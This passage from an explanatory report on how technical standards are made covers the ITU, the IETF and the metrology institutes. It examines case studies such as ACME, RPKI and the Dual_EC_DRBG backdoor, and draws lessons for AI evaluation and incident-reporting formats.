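| Preparation | The ITU Council settles the conference agenda, preferably two years ahead; study groups prepare options | A study group consents to a mature draft | A study group determines that a draft is mature |
| Consultation | A preparatory meeting reports on the options | States and member companies have four weeks to comment | States have at least three months to reply |
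| Objections | Delegates negotiate at the conference | Experts revise the text for a further three-week review, or send it to the next meeting | The draft proceeds only if 70% of the states that reply agree |
| Decision | A world conference, every three to four years | Automatic if nobody makes a substantive comment; otherwise at a meeting, where one state's objection is not enough to block it | At the next meeting, if no state present objects |

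The union introduced the fast procedure in 2001, under which an uncontroversial text can pass in little more than a month. The slower procedure is for texts with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on telephone numbering and charges. It often takes most of a year because study groups usually meet only once or twice a year. It also gives every state at the meeting a veto, so a state that dislikes a draft has good reason to argue that the draft raises a policy question. The union uses the same procedures for its work on AI.

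The Radio Regulations bind states more firmly, but with exceptions. A state can enter reservations when it signs a revision. If a signatory doesn't announce a decision within 36 months of the revision taking effect, the union treats the state as having accepted it. Military radio is largely exempt, as it was in 1906, although states should respect the distress rules as far as possible. A Recommendation can also become binding if a world conference incorporates it in the regulations by reference.

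### Dubai, 2012

In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone companies exchange international traffic and pay each other for it. By then, private firms had replaced many state monopolies and much of the traffic had moved to the internet. Some states wanted the treaty to cover the internet too.

The most ambitious proposals failed. Russia and several Arab states had wanted governments to have a larger role in managing the internet, and a group of European operators had wanted senders of data to pay for its delivery. The remaining provisions looked mild. One new article called on states to try to keep networks secure, and another called on them to try to limit unsolicited bulk messages (spam). A non-binding resolution attached to the treaty encouraged the union to take part in discussions of internet policy.

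Supporters wanted these texts because spam used up bandwidth that poor countries bought at high prices, and because those countries' governments had little influence in the private bodies that ran the internet. Opponents, led by the United States, replied that an operator has to examine messages to identify spam, and that authoritarian governments could cite both articles to justify censorship. A sentence excluding the content of telecommunications from the regulations did not reassure them. They also wanted engineers, companies and civil society to keep their role in running the internet, which a treaty between governments might reduce.

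Negotiations finally broke down over a line in the preamble recognising member states' right of access to international telecommunication services. African states and others backed it, partly because sanctions had cut some countries off from online services. Opponents objected that it gave governments a right in a passage about human rights. The union's leadership had promised to proceed by consensus, but Iran called for a vote, and the line passed 77 to 33, with eight abstentions. The United States then announced that it would not sign.

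In the end, 89 states signed and 55 did not. The signatories included China, Russia, Brazil, South Korea and Mexico, while India, Japan, Kenya and most of Europe stayed out, so the split did not simply follow wealth or type of government. The telephone network kept working because states that rejected the new text could still apply the 1988 one.

Delegates in Berlin faced a similar problem in 1906 and put the disputed clause in a separate agreement so that Britain could sign the rest. In Dubai the internet resolution was non-binding, but the articles on spam and security and the line on access were in the treaty itself. A state that wanted only the clauses on clearer roaming prices, for example, had to sign the whole treaty.

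### The New IP proposals

The next dispute was over a research proposal. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telephone companies and China's industry ministry asked an ITU advisory group to plan work on "New IP", a possible successor to the Internet Protocol (IP), which governs how computers address and forward packets of data. They argued that IP does not guarantee that data will arrive, or when, and that remote surgery, factory control and holographic calls would need firmer guarantees. The proposal also included more flexible addresses and built-in security.

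The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the Internet Protocol, replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet these needs. Its engineers were already working on guaranteed delivery times. It warned that a separate replacement could split the internet into networks that did not work together. Several Western governments also objected to moving the design of the internet's core into an organisation of states. Press reports that year also raised the fear that built-in identity checks would let a central authority cut off a user. Huawei denied any such purpose and said the research was technical and open to everyone.

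Each side had a reasonable technical case, but the proposal also raised two political questions: whether states or engineers should maintain the internet's central specification, and who could use the new security features to block someone. The United States was then urging its allies to keep Huawei out of their mobile networks, which made the dispute more political.

The ITU's study groups did not agree to start the work. Supporters brought back parts of it under other names, including "future vertical communication networks", but the union's standardisation assembly in 2022 did not take up the plan for a new protocol. Unlike the Dubai treaty, the plan failed before anyone had to vote on a finished text.

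## Internet standards made without governments in charge

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose engineers opposed New IP, lets anyone join its mailing lists and propose a specification. Most people take part at their employers' expense. Nobody has to use its standards, yet most of the world's data traffic depends on them. Some spread within a few years, while others have taken decades.

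### From draft to standard

An IETF specification begins as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can post online. The draft expires after six months unless its author updates it. If it attracts enough interest, a working group takes it over and revises it, mainly by email.

The chair of the working group decides when the group has reached "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the chair should look for unanswered objections, not count supporters. Suppose 100 people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers that objection, there is no consensus. But if a company sends 100 employees to demand an algorithm that the group has already considered and rejected for good reasons, the chair can still declare consensus against it, provided they have no new argument. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum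 for or against a proposal, which shows where to start the discussion without producing a count.

Rough consensus makes it hard to win by bringing in more supporters. Voting would be impractical anyway, because the IETF has no members and so no way to decide who could vote. But the method relies heavily on the chair's judgement, although participants can appeal. Resnick also complained that many groups were drifting into majority rule.

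A finished draft goes to a steering group of senior engineers. A committee of volunteers drawn by lot selects the group's members. The steering group invites comments from anyone for at least two weeks and then decides whether to publish. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) described this procedure and three levels of standard. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) cut the levels to two. A Proposed Standard must be stable and well reviewed, but usually needs no working software. An Internet Standard needs at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use.

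The engineer David Clark summed up the IETF's creed in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". However, the IETF's rules require running code only at the second of two levels of standard. The vast majority of specifications never get past the first level, Proposed Standard, and engineers use them anyway. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a planned replacement for these rules, keeps both levels.

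The Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) completed all the steps to become a Proposed Standard. A website needs a certificate to encrypt its connections, and the issuer must first check that the applicant controls the site. Administrators used to do their part by hand, a process the IETF called complex and error-prone. With ACME, the issuer sends the web server a random code, the server publishes it at an agreed address on the site, and the issuer checks that it is there before issuing the certificate.

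Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, began using an early draft in 2015, and an IETF working group took over the text. By August 2018 it had reached version 14, which Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*, wrote for the group. They came from the network equipment maker Cisco, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Let's Encrypt and the University of Michigan. During the final review, a member of the steering group pointed out that outsiders could read some account records, so the authors required clients to sign their requests. The steering group approved version 18, and the standard appeared in March 2019 as RFC 8555. (RFC stands for "Request for Comments", the series in which the IETF publishes its documents.)

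Running code came almost four years before the standard. This early start meant that Let's Encrypt had to support both the first version and the incompatible final protocol until 2021. But Aas (2019), in *The ACME Protocol is an IETF Standard*, noted that the standard let developers concentrate on one protocol and made it easier for websites to switch issuers.

### The protocols that governments preferred

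The internet's protocols, the Transmission Control Protocol and Internet Protocol (TCP/IP), came from research that the US Defense Department funded. Their rival in the 1980s was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a more ambitious set of standards that committees of the International Organization for Standardization began to write in 1977. By the mid-1980s, the main computer companies, telephone companies and European governments supported OSI, and even the Defense Department planned to switch to it. The US government required its agencies to specify OSI when they bought network products, and enforcement began in August 1990, according to *GOSIP overview*.

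The historian Andrew Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, blames OSI's failure largely on its process. Anyone with an interest could take part, including companies that benefited from delay. When computer and telephone engineers disagreed about how to send data, the committees included both methods, which made the standards larger and more complicated. Network companies also had to buy paper copies of the standards, while TCP/IP was free and already worked. Chiappa (2013), who took part in the internet's early development, added in *OSI* that TCP/IP's head start in users mattered a great deal, because a larger network is more useful to join. The US government dropped the purchasing rule in May 1995, according to NIST's *Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies (POSIT)* (1995).

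State support still mattered. The US government backed both TCP/IP and its rival, OSI. It paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, and on 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the old protocol on its own research network, so contractors had to switch to stay connected. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) summarizes Russell's argument that OSI was in an important sense the more open project, because the internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy.

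The US government had more success getting network standards adopted when it funded free software and set a deadline on a network it controlled than when it told its agencies what to buy. A government that wants others to adopt a format for reporting AI incidents could similarly fund free reporting software and start using the format itself.

### Who keeps the lists

Internet standards also need registries. Browsers connect to port 443 for encrypted web pages because a public list assigns that number to encrypted web traffic. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps thousands of such lists for the IETF. It also maintains the list of top-level domains, such as .com and .jp. IANA gives blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries, which distribute them to network operators.

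Registries let people extend a standard without rewriting it. ACME, for example, has a registry of methods for checking that an applicant controls a website. Anyone can add a method if a published specification describes it and an expert approves. Engineers added one in 2020 without changing the main text. The designers of an AI incident format could manage their list of incident types the same way.

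For many years the computer scientist Jon Postel ran IANA at the University of Southern California under US government contracts. In 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, began to take over. The US Commerce Department kept a contract with ICANN and had to approve every change to the list of top-level domains. Other governments disliked this because the US government could in theory have removed a country's domain.

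In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the department announced that it would give up this role. It ruled out handing the role to governments or an intergovernmental body. Engineers, companies and civil society groups spent two years on a replacement plan. Some Republicans in Congress objected that the change would give authoritarian states more influence, and four US states sued to stop it, but a judge refused to intervene. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

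An ICANN affiliate now maintains the IETF's registries. The IETF can end its agreement with ICANN on six months' notice and move the registries elsewhere, which gives the affiliate a reason to follow the IETF's instructions. Governments advise ICANN through a committee. Ordinary users noticed no change in 2016, because the same staff kept the same registries and network operators continued to use them.

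### Why some standards spread faster than others

A standard can be sound, free and useful to everyone, and still spread slowly if the adopter pays and others get the benefit. Compare web encryption, which ACME made easy, with three other IETF technologies:

- IPv6, a newer version of the Internet Protocol, has far more addresses than the old version, IPv4.
- DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses.
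- The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce routes to them.

The web encryption figure comes from *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026) by the security company Qrator Labs. The IPv6 figures are from *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) by APNIC, the regional registry for Asia and the Pacific. The DNSSEC rates are from the trade website CircleID, and the share of signed routes is from Hermoso's *Routing security in APAC* (2026).

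| Technology | First published | Measured adoption | What a lone adopter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACME, for web encryption | March 2019, in use from 2015 | More than 95% of web traffic encrypted, March 2026 (Qrator Labs) | A certificate within seconds |
| IPv6 | December 1995 | 50% of Google's users; 42% of users worldwide, April 2026 (APNIC) | More addresses, but it still needs IPv4 to reach everyone |
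| DNSSEC | January 1997 | 7% of domains signed; 36% of users' queries checked, 2025 (CircleID) | Little, unless the other side takes part |
| RPKI | February 2012 | 60.3% of routes signed and valid, early 2026 (Hermoso) | Little, unless other networks reject false routes |

The first figure covers all encrypted web traffic, including traffic to sites that obtain certificates without ACME. In late 2015, only about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. A website that switches to encryption protects its visitors immediately, even if other websites don't switch. Free certificates removed most of the cost of switching, and browser makers pressed sites to do it. From July 2018, Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". In 2025, browser makers and certificate issuers agreed to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029, which will make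 renewal by hand impractical for most sites.

An early adopter of IPv6 gained much less. IPv4 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and IANA handed out its last free blocks in February 2011. But an IPv6 computer cannot communicate directly with an IPv4 one, so a company that adopted IPv6 had to keep running IPv4 too. Established providers found it easier to make many customers share one address. IEEE Spectrum estimated that IPv6 carried about 1% of internet traffic in 2013, some 17 years after the standard was published.

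The scarcity of IPv4 addresses eventually gave networks a stronger reason to adopt IPv6, especially newcomers without a stock of old addresses. APNIC cites Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator that built its network around IPv6. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services matching IPv4* reports that Amazon has also charged cloud customers half a cent an hour, or about $44 a year, for each public IPv4 address since 2024.

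Estimates of IPv6 use depend on what researchers count. Google counts visitors to its own services, while APNIC tests users through online advertisements and weights each country by its number of internet users. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that YouTube viewers were not representative and said that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at a large internet exchange in Seattle.

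DNSSEC protects users only if the owner of a domain signs its records and the user's internet provider checks the signatures. A faulty signature can make a website unreachable. In September 2021 a failed attempt to introduce DNSSEC cut some users off from the workplace messaging service Slack for up to a day. Web encryption already defeats many of the same attacks, which further weakens the case for DNSSEC. APNIC (2025) found that some providers, including networks in Norway and South Africa, were switching the checks off.

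The table's two rates also don't show how rarely both sides take part. In September 2026, about 10% of queries to a large public service run by the internet company Cloudflare were for signed domains, but only 0.54% were protected end to end, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026).

DNSSEC spread where governments or registries changed the incentives. After a researcher revealed a serious flaw in the domain name system in 2008, the US government ordered its agencies to sign their domains. The Dutch and Swedish registries gave discounts for signed names. Several national registries have since automated the work, but registries for generic domains such as .com, which accounts for 42% of all domain names, need ICANN's approval to do the same, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026).

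RPKI has a similar division of labour. Networks tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the neighbours normally accept these announcements. In February 2008, Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread abroad and took YouTube offline for much of the world for about two hours. In an example from Li, Xu and Chung's *RScope (or RoVista+)*, the holder of the addresses beginning 129.21 can use RPKI to sign a record naming network 4385 as their source. Other networks can then reject announcements that name a different source. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) explains that both steps are necessary because signing gives little protection until other networks do this filtering. Filtering also has some features of a collaboration problem, since each network bears the costs of its own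 filtering while much of the benefit goes to others.

RPKI has spread much further than domain signing, although it is 15 years younger. Signing a route is fairly simple, and several large carriers began filtering routes around 2019 and 2020, after a series of outages and traffic thefts. Address space is also concentrated among relatively few organisations. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) calculated in *ru-RPKI-ready* that action by ten organisations could raise global coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6. China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% within months, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs* by Kentik, a network monitoring company.

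Even with signed routes, an attacker can get a false route past the check by claiming to be a neighbour of the legitimate network and putting that network's number at the end of the route. A newer kind of record lists each network's real providers so that others can detect such claims, but *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (APNIC, 2026) reports that only about 0.5% of networks had published one early in 2026.

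Filing AI incident reports raises the same incentive problem as RPKI. It may also share RPKI's advantage, since a handful of companies develop most frontier models. If a few of them and their largest customers adopted a format or a model identifier, coverage could rise quickly. But just as signing routes helps only if networks filter out invalid ones, an identifier improves safety only if hospitals, regulators and cloud companies check it.

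### Politics and trust in a technical text

Some IETF decisions are hard to describe as engineering that stands apart from politics, though participants often present their work that way. In 2000 the IETF declined to build wiretapping requirements into its standards. It went further in May 2014, after Snowden's disclosures, when Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig's *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258) committed it to designing protocols that make mass surveillance harder where possible. Farrell and Tschofenig used "attack" in a technical sense that applies equally to spies, companies and criminals. They reasoned that a protocol cannot distinguish a well-meaning eavesdropper from a malicious one.

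This technical argument is reasonable, but the policy still benefits some groups and harms others. When the IETF revised the main web encryption protocol, banks asked it to keep an older method that let them inspect traffic inside their own data centres. The working group refused, and the new version appeared in 2018 without it. Police and intelligence agencies also lose access when more traffic is encrypted. Agreement was possible because people who cared about these losses had no veto, unlike states under the International Telecommunication Union's slower procedure.

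Experts can also abuse others' trust. The US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. In 2006 it became an American standard through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it also entered an international standard. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted messages.

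The method used two points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, which the standard printed without explaining where they came from. At each step the generator multiplies *Q* by a secret number *s* and outputs most of the result. It then multiplies *P* by *s* to get the next secret number. Normally nobody can work back from *sQ* to *s*. But whoever chose the points could have secretly picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each result, so that person would have to try about 65,000 possibilities to recover *sQ*, which takes a computer little time. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later outputs.

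Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out publicly in 2007, but NIST left the method in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that leaked documents indicated the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then advised against the method and later removed it. By then it had been used in products including Juniper Networks' firewalls. Juniper used a different *Q*, which intruders replaced with their own in 2012, apparently to read customers' traffic. The company discovered the change only in 2015.

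Certification made the problem worse because products that needed US government approval had to use the published points. A laboratory could correctly certify that a product met the standard and, by doing so, approve a product with the weakness.

The IETF did not standardise Dual_EC_DRBG, but the NSA could still take part in its open process. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a draft that would have made the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG easier to exploit in web encryption. The draft never became a standard.

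A developer that writes an AI evaluation protocol could gain a similar hidden advantage, for example by choosing tasks its own model had already trained on. Reviewers could ask the developer to document how it chose each task and setting, and let competitors replace some of them with their own.

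## How measurement laboratories came to trust each other's results

As Dual_EC_DRBG showed, a laboratory that certifies products against a faulty reference spreads the fault. Laboratories that checked weights and rulers met this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1821 the American minister in Paris obtained a platinum kilogram that the physicist François Arago had certified as within 1 milligram of the French original. The United States later used it as the reference for the brass kilograms it supplied to its states. For 58 years nobody compared it with a standard of recognised authority. According to NIST, the new International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name) found in 1884 that it was 4.63 milligrams too light, an error that a chemist might notice, though a grocer would not.

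### The Metre Convention

The demand for a shared reference came largely from geodesists, who measure the size and shape of the earth. Their surveys crossed borders, so they needed a unit of length that every country could reproduce. At a conference in Berlin in 1867, they called for a new European metre and an international bureau of weights and measures. *The origins of the metric system in France and the Metre Convention* (Débarbat and Quinn, 2019) recounts that this alarmed French scientists, because nothing guaranteed that the bureau would be in France. The French government invited other states to a commission in Paris, but proposed that a French committee make the new standards. The commission first met in August 1870, when France was at war with Prussia and many delegates could not come.

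Delegates from 20 states met again in Paris in March 1875. All wanted an institute to produce and distribute the new standards, but three delegations opposed making it permanent. Britain expected the costs to grow, feared setting a precedent for other international offices, and had no interest in adopting the metric system. The Dutch delegate thought the institute would have too much power and would attract poor scientists, because little interesting work would remain once the standards were ready. Portugal's delegate was Arthur Morin, who ran a scientific institute in Paris and wanted it to do the work. France, which had been at war with Germany four years earlier, eventually backed a permanent, neutral institute, and the German delegate helped to defeat a last-minute attempt to postpone the decision.

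On 20 May 1875, 17 states signed the Metre Convention, including Germany, France, Russia, Turkey, Brazil and the United States. Portugal signed too, but Britain, Greece and the Netherlands did not. BIPM's *The Metre Convention and Annexed Regulations* sets out an arrangement with three levels:

- The bureau is a permanent laboratory at Sèvres, near Paris, which the members pay for jointly.
- An international committee supervises the bureau. It began with 14 members and has had 18 since 1921, each from a different state.
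- A general conference of all member governments meets at least once every six years. Each state has one vote.

The vault for the original metre and kilogram needed three keys. The director of the French archives, the president of the committee and the director of the bureau each held one. After 12 years, a state could leave on a year's notice, but it would lose its ownership share in the bureau and the originals.

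No article required members to use metric units domestically. The bureau's duties included comparing the new standards with non-metric ones, and a country's contribution depended partly on how widely it used the metric system.

The United States made metric units lawful in 1866 but not compulsory. It received two metre bars and two kilograms in 1889, when the members shared out copies of the new standards by lot. In 1893 the Treasury made the international metre and kilogram the basis of the yard and the pound. Americans could still buy goods by the pound, which now had a better reference.

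Britain changed its mind and joined the Metre Convention in 1884, and so received prototype kilogram number 18. It legalised metric units for all purposes in 1896, again without requiring their use, and a bill to make them compulsory failed in the House of Commons in 1904, according to the UK Metric Association's *Metrication timeline*.

Other members gained different things. Geodesists in Germany and elsewhere got their common unit of length, and France kept the bureau on its territory. Governments, universities and instrument makers could also send their standards to the bureau for calibration, a service it opened in 1878. By the end of the century it was doing up to 100 calibrations a year.

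### A chain of calibrations

Calibrating an instrument means comparing it with a more accurate one and recording the difference. Under the official definition, given in BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023), a measurement is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. Each calibration adds to the uncertainty, the range around the measured value that probably contains the true value.

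A mid-twentieth-century chart from NIST shows the chain of mass calibrations in the United States. BIPM calibrated the national kilogram, number 20, against the international one. The national laboratory calibrated its working weights against number 20, then used them to calibrate each state's reference weights. The states then calibrated the weights that city and county inspectors used.

Suppose a national institute calibrates a company's 1-kilogram weight with an uncertainty of 3 milligrams. The company uses this weight to calibrate a factory's weight, which adds an uncertainty of 4 milligrams. The factory then uses its weight to check a workshop scale, which adds 12 milligrams. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the uncertainty is 5 milligrams for the factory's weight and 13 for the scale. Even a perfect national standard would only reduce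 the scale's uncertainty to 12.6 milligrams.

The comparisons in this chain have to be repeated. The metre bar that served as the American standard from 1889 to 1960 went back to the bureau four times to be compared again, according to Penzes's *Time Line for the Definition of the Meter*.

A country that cannot afford its own top-level standard may trace its measurements to another country's institute or to BIPM, and it then depends on that institute's competence. Traceability shows which national institute a measurement leads back to, but a buyer in Brazil who receives a German certificate also needs to know whether the German and Brazilian institutes' measurements agree.

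### The arrangement of 1999

In October 1999, national measurement institutes from 38 states and two international organisations signed an arrangement to recognise each other's measurement standards and certificates. The text, BIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003), describes the arrangement as "not a diplomatic treaty" and says it creates no binding obligations in national or international law. The institutes' directors signed with their governments' approval and can withdraw on six months' notice.

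The main procedure is the key comparison. A committee of specialists in a field such as mass or electricity chooses a measurement that tests the field's principal techniques. The participating institutes measure the same object, for example a metal weight that travels from one to the next, and report their values and uncertainties. The committee uses these results to determine a reference value, often an average that gives more weight to results with smaller uncertainties. BIPM then publishes each institute's result, its deviation from the reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation.

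Worldwide comparisons are normally for the most experienced laboratories. Regional organisations run comparisons for other institutes, and some laboratories take part in both to link the results. For example, a laboratory might measure 2 micrograms above the reference value in the worldwide comparison. If another institute then measures 3 micrograms higher than that laboratory in the regional comparison, it is about 5 micrograms above the reference value.

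According to the arrangement, some participants' results may be closer to the correct value than the reference value is. A comparison will also not reveal a mistake that every laboratory makes.

Each institute also declares what it can do for customers, such as calibrating weights of a given size with a stated uncertainty. Specialists from its own region review the claim first, then specialists from other regions. The claim enters a public database only after all the reviewing regions approve it. Reviewers may visit the laboratory, and its regional organisation must review its quality management in full at least every five years.

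The other institutes then recognise certificates that fall within the published claims. This recognition does not oblige customs officers or regulators to accept the certificates, although governments can use the results as a technical basis for trade agreements. The institute that made a measurement remains solely responsible for it.

### When a result is too far off

Laboratories often judge a result by its normalised error. This is the difference between the laboratory's value and the reference value, divided by the square root of the sum of their squared expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is one wide enough to give, usually, 95% confidence. In symbols, with the laboratory's value *x* and uncertainty *U*, and the reference value *r* and uncertainty *V*:

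*E* = |*x* − *r*| / √(*U*² + *V*²)

Suppose several laboratories measure the volume of a glass flask. The reference value is 100.000 millilitres, with an uncertainty of 0.004. Laboratory A reports 100.012, with an uncertainty of 0.010. The normalised error is the difference between the two values, 0.012, divided by the square root of 0.010² + 0.004², which is about 0.0108. The result is about 1.11.

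| Laboratory | Value (ml) | Stated uncertainty (ml) | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.012 | 0.010 | 1.11 |
| A, with a wider claim | 100.012 | 0.012 | 0.95 |
| B | 99.997 | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| C | 100.030 | 0.050 | 0.60 |

A result above 1 means the difference is larger than the stated uncertainties can easily explain, so Laboratory A must find the cause or state a larger uncertainty. Laboratory C is further from the reference value than A but passes because it claimed less precision.

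A competent laboratory's normalised error will exceed 1 by chance in about one comparison in 20, so a single result above 1 does not prove that something is wrong. The formula also assumes that the laboratory's own measurement did not contribute to the reference value. If it did, and the reference value is an average weighted by the inverse squares of the uncertainties, the plus sign under the square root becomes a minus, and A's normalised error rises to 1.31.

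Under the arrangement, if a significant deviation remains unresolved, BIPM notes it in the database. The institute whose result deviated must then withdraw the affected service or state a larger uncertainty for it.

This rule deals with the risk that an institute could attract customers by claiming more precision than it achieves, which a customer would find hard to detect. Key comparisons expose claimed uncertainties that are too narrow. Institutes also have a reason not to claim uncertainties that are too wide, because customers who need precision will go elsewhere. The penalty for a poor result is mild, which probably makes institutes more willing to take part.

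### A century of comparisons and a new kilogram

The directors initialled a draft of the arrangement in February 1998 and signed it in October 1999, building on much older work. BIPM had compared metre bars and kilograms for the first general conference in 1889, and four countries had compared their electrical standards in 1910. The arrangement's first provisional results came from comparisons made since about 1988. It came fully into force in January 2005, after a transitional period, according to AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page from Japan's national institute. By November 2026 the arrangement's database covered 262 participants, 1,290 key comparisons and 26,448 approved claims, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*.

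Changing a unit's definition could take just as long. In 1892 the physicist Albert Michelson, working at the bureau, measured the metre in wavelengths of light, but the members did not redefine the metre that way until 1960. Débarbat and Quinn explain that mechanical measurement was already good enough for practical needs, and that the light from available lamps was less pure than scientists had expected.

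The kilogram was harder. From 1889 to 2019 it was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder in the bureau's vault. Over a century, the masses of the cylinder and its national copies diverged by roughly 50 micrograms. Because the cylinder was exactly 1 kilogram by definition, comparing it with the copies could not show which had changed.

In 2011 the general conference endorsed a plan to define the kilogram through the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics. Before fixing its number, laboratories had to measure it as accurately as possible in terms of the old kilogram, or the unit would have jumped. *Precision measurements of the Planck and Avogadro constants* (2013) describes two methods:

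- A watt balance, now called a Kibble balance, weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. Quantum effects link the electrical measurements to the Planck constant.
- The silicon method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. Researchers divide the sphere's volume by the volume that each atom occupies in the crystal. This gives the Avogadro constant, the number of atoms in a standard amount of a substance, from which they can calculate the Planck constant very accurately.

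*Proposal for new experimental schemes to realize the Avogadro constant* reports that the best early silicon result had an uncertainty of 3.1 parts in 10 million, or 310 micrograms in a kilogram, and warns that there were too few independent measurements. In 2010 the specialist committee on mass recommended that at least three independent experiments, covering both methods, should reach 5 parts in 100 million, with at least one reaching 2 parts in 100 million. The results also had to agree with one another. *On new definitions of SI base units* (2014) reports that three experiments had met the precision requirement by then.

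Agreement took longer. *Progress on accurate measurement of the Planck constant* (2014) reports that Canada's watt balance gave a value for the constant that was higher than the 2011 silicon result by the equivalent of 30 micrograms in a kilogram. The American balance gave a value 53 micrograms lower than the silicon result, so two instruments of the same type differed by 83 micrograms.

The silicon results also conflicted with each other. Silicon atoms can have different masses, so researchers had to know the exact mixture in the spheres. The Canadian laboratory measured the mixture again and got a result 62 micrograms above the original, which agreed with the result from its own balance. Japanese and American laboratories then measured the mixture too, and both results came within 5 micrograms of the original. This suggested that the Canadian measurement of the mixture had caused the conflict.

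Later experiments converged, and the general conference adopted the new definition in November 2018. It took effect on 20 May 2019, 144 years after the signing of the Metre Convention. Shops and factories did not have to change anything. Laboratories can now produce a kilogram without referring to the old cylinder, but they still have to check that their kilograms agree. BIPM's *CIPM MRA Comparison reports* includes a comparison published in 2026.

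### Conditions for comparison

Laboratories could compare their results only if they had defined the quantity they were measuring. Those measuring a flask's volume, for example, must agree on the temperature at which the volume is specified, or their results may differ because they measured different things. Some chemical measurements are hard to relate to the international units. In exceptional cases, the committee may decide that no reference value is appropriate and publish only the differences between pairs of laboratories.

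The object also has to stay stable while it travels, or change in a way the laboratories can measure. A platinum weight may change by a few micrograms in a decade, but a developer can update an AI model between two laboratories' tests.

Laboratories must state their uncertainties as well. Without them, nobody can tell whether measurements of 100.012 and 100.000 millilitres conflict. Two laboratories may also report the same value by luck, even though one uses a much less reliable method.

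Finally, the institutes have to let others see their errors. Anyone can look up the participants' names, results and claims in the database for free, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015). In return, an institute gets its certificates recognized abroad, and it can usually deal with a bad result by improving its method or claiming less precision.

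## A common format for AI incident reports

AI developers have no shared database of errors like the one the measurement institutes have. They mostly describe their accidents in blog posts, if at all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition covers events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

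### The parts of a reporting system

A reporting system has at least eight parts. Some affect only how people record an event, while others oblige somebody to act.

| Part | What it settles | Format or duty |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which events count as incidents | Format |
| Threshold | Which incidents somebody must report | Duty |
| Fields | What a report contains, and in what order | Format, unless a compulsory field reveals a secret |
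| Severity scale | How to rank incidents | Format |
| Deadline | How soon the report is due | Duty |
| Recipient | Who gets the report | Duty |
| Confidentiality | What the recipient may pass on | Duty |
| Investigation | Who finds out what happened, and with what powers | Duty |

A definition also becomes part of a legal duty when a law uses it to decide who must report. Three US states have passed such laws. Each defines only the very serious events that a developer must report, so less serious events have no legal name and leave no official record.

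The definition of an incident also affects statistics. Suppose two countries each have 10 harmful incidents and 30 near misses in a year. If one counts only the harmful incidents and the other counts both, they publish totals of 10 and 40, and the first country looks four times as safe.

The fields in an incident report depend much less on the duty to file it. In *AI Incidents*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2025) proposed a standard set of components for mandatory reports and recommended it for voluntary and citizen reports too. If the same fields suit all three, governments can agree on them before they agree on who must file.

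### How aviation and nuclear power record accidents

Proposals for AI often borrow from older industries. For example, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with aviation, civil nuclear power and some biological research as sectors that could endanger national security.

Aviation has the most complete system. Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization, covers accident investigation. It defines an accident as an event in which someone on board dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers major structural damage, or the aircraft disappears. For statistics, a death counts if it occurs within 30 days of the accident. A serious incident is an event that nearly became an accident, such as a near-collision between two airliners on a runway.

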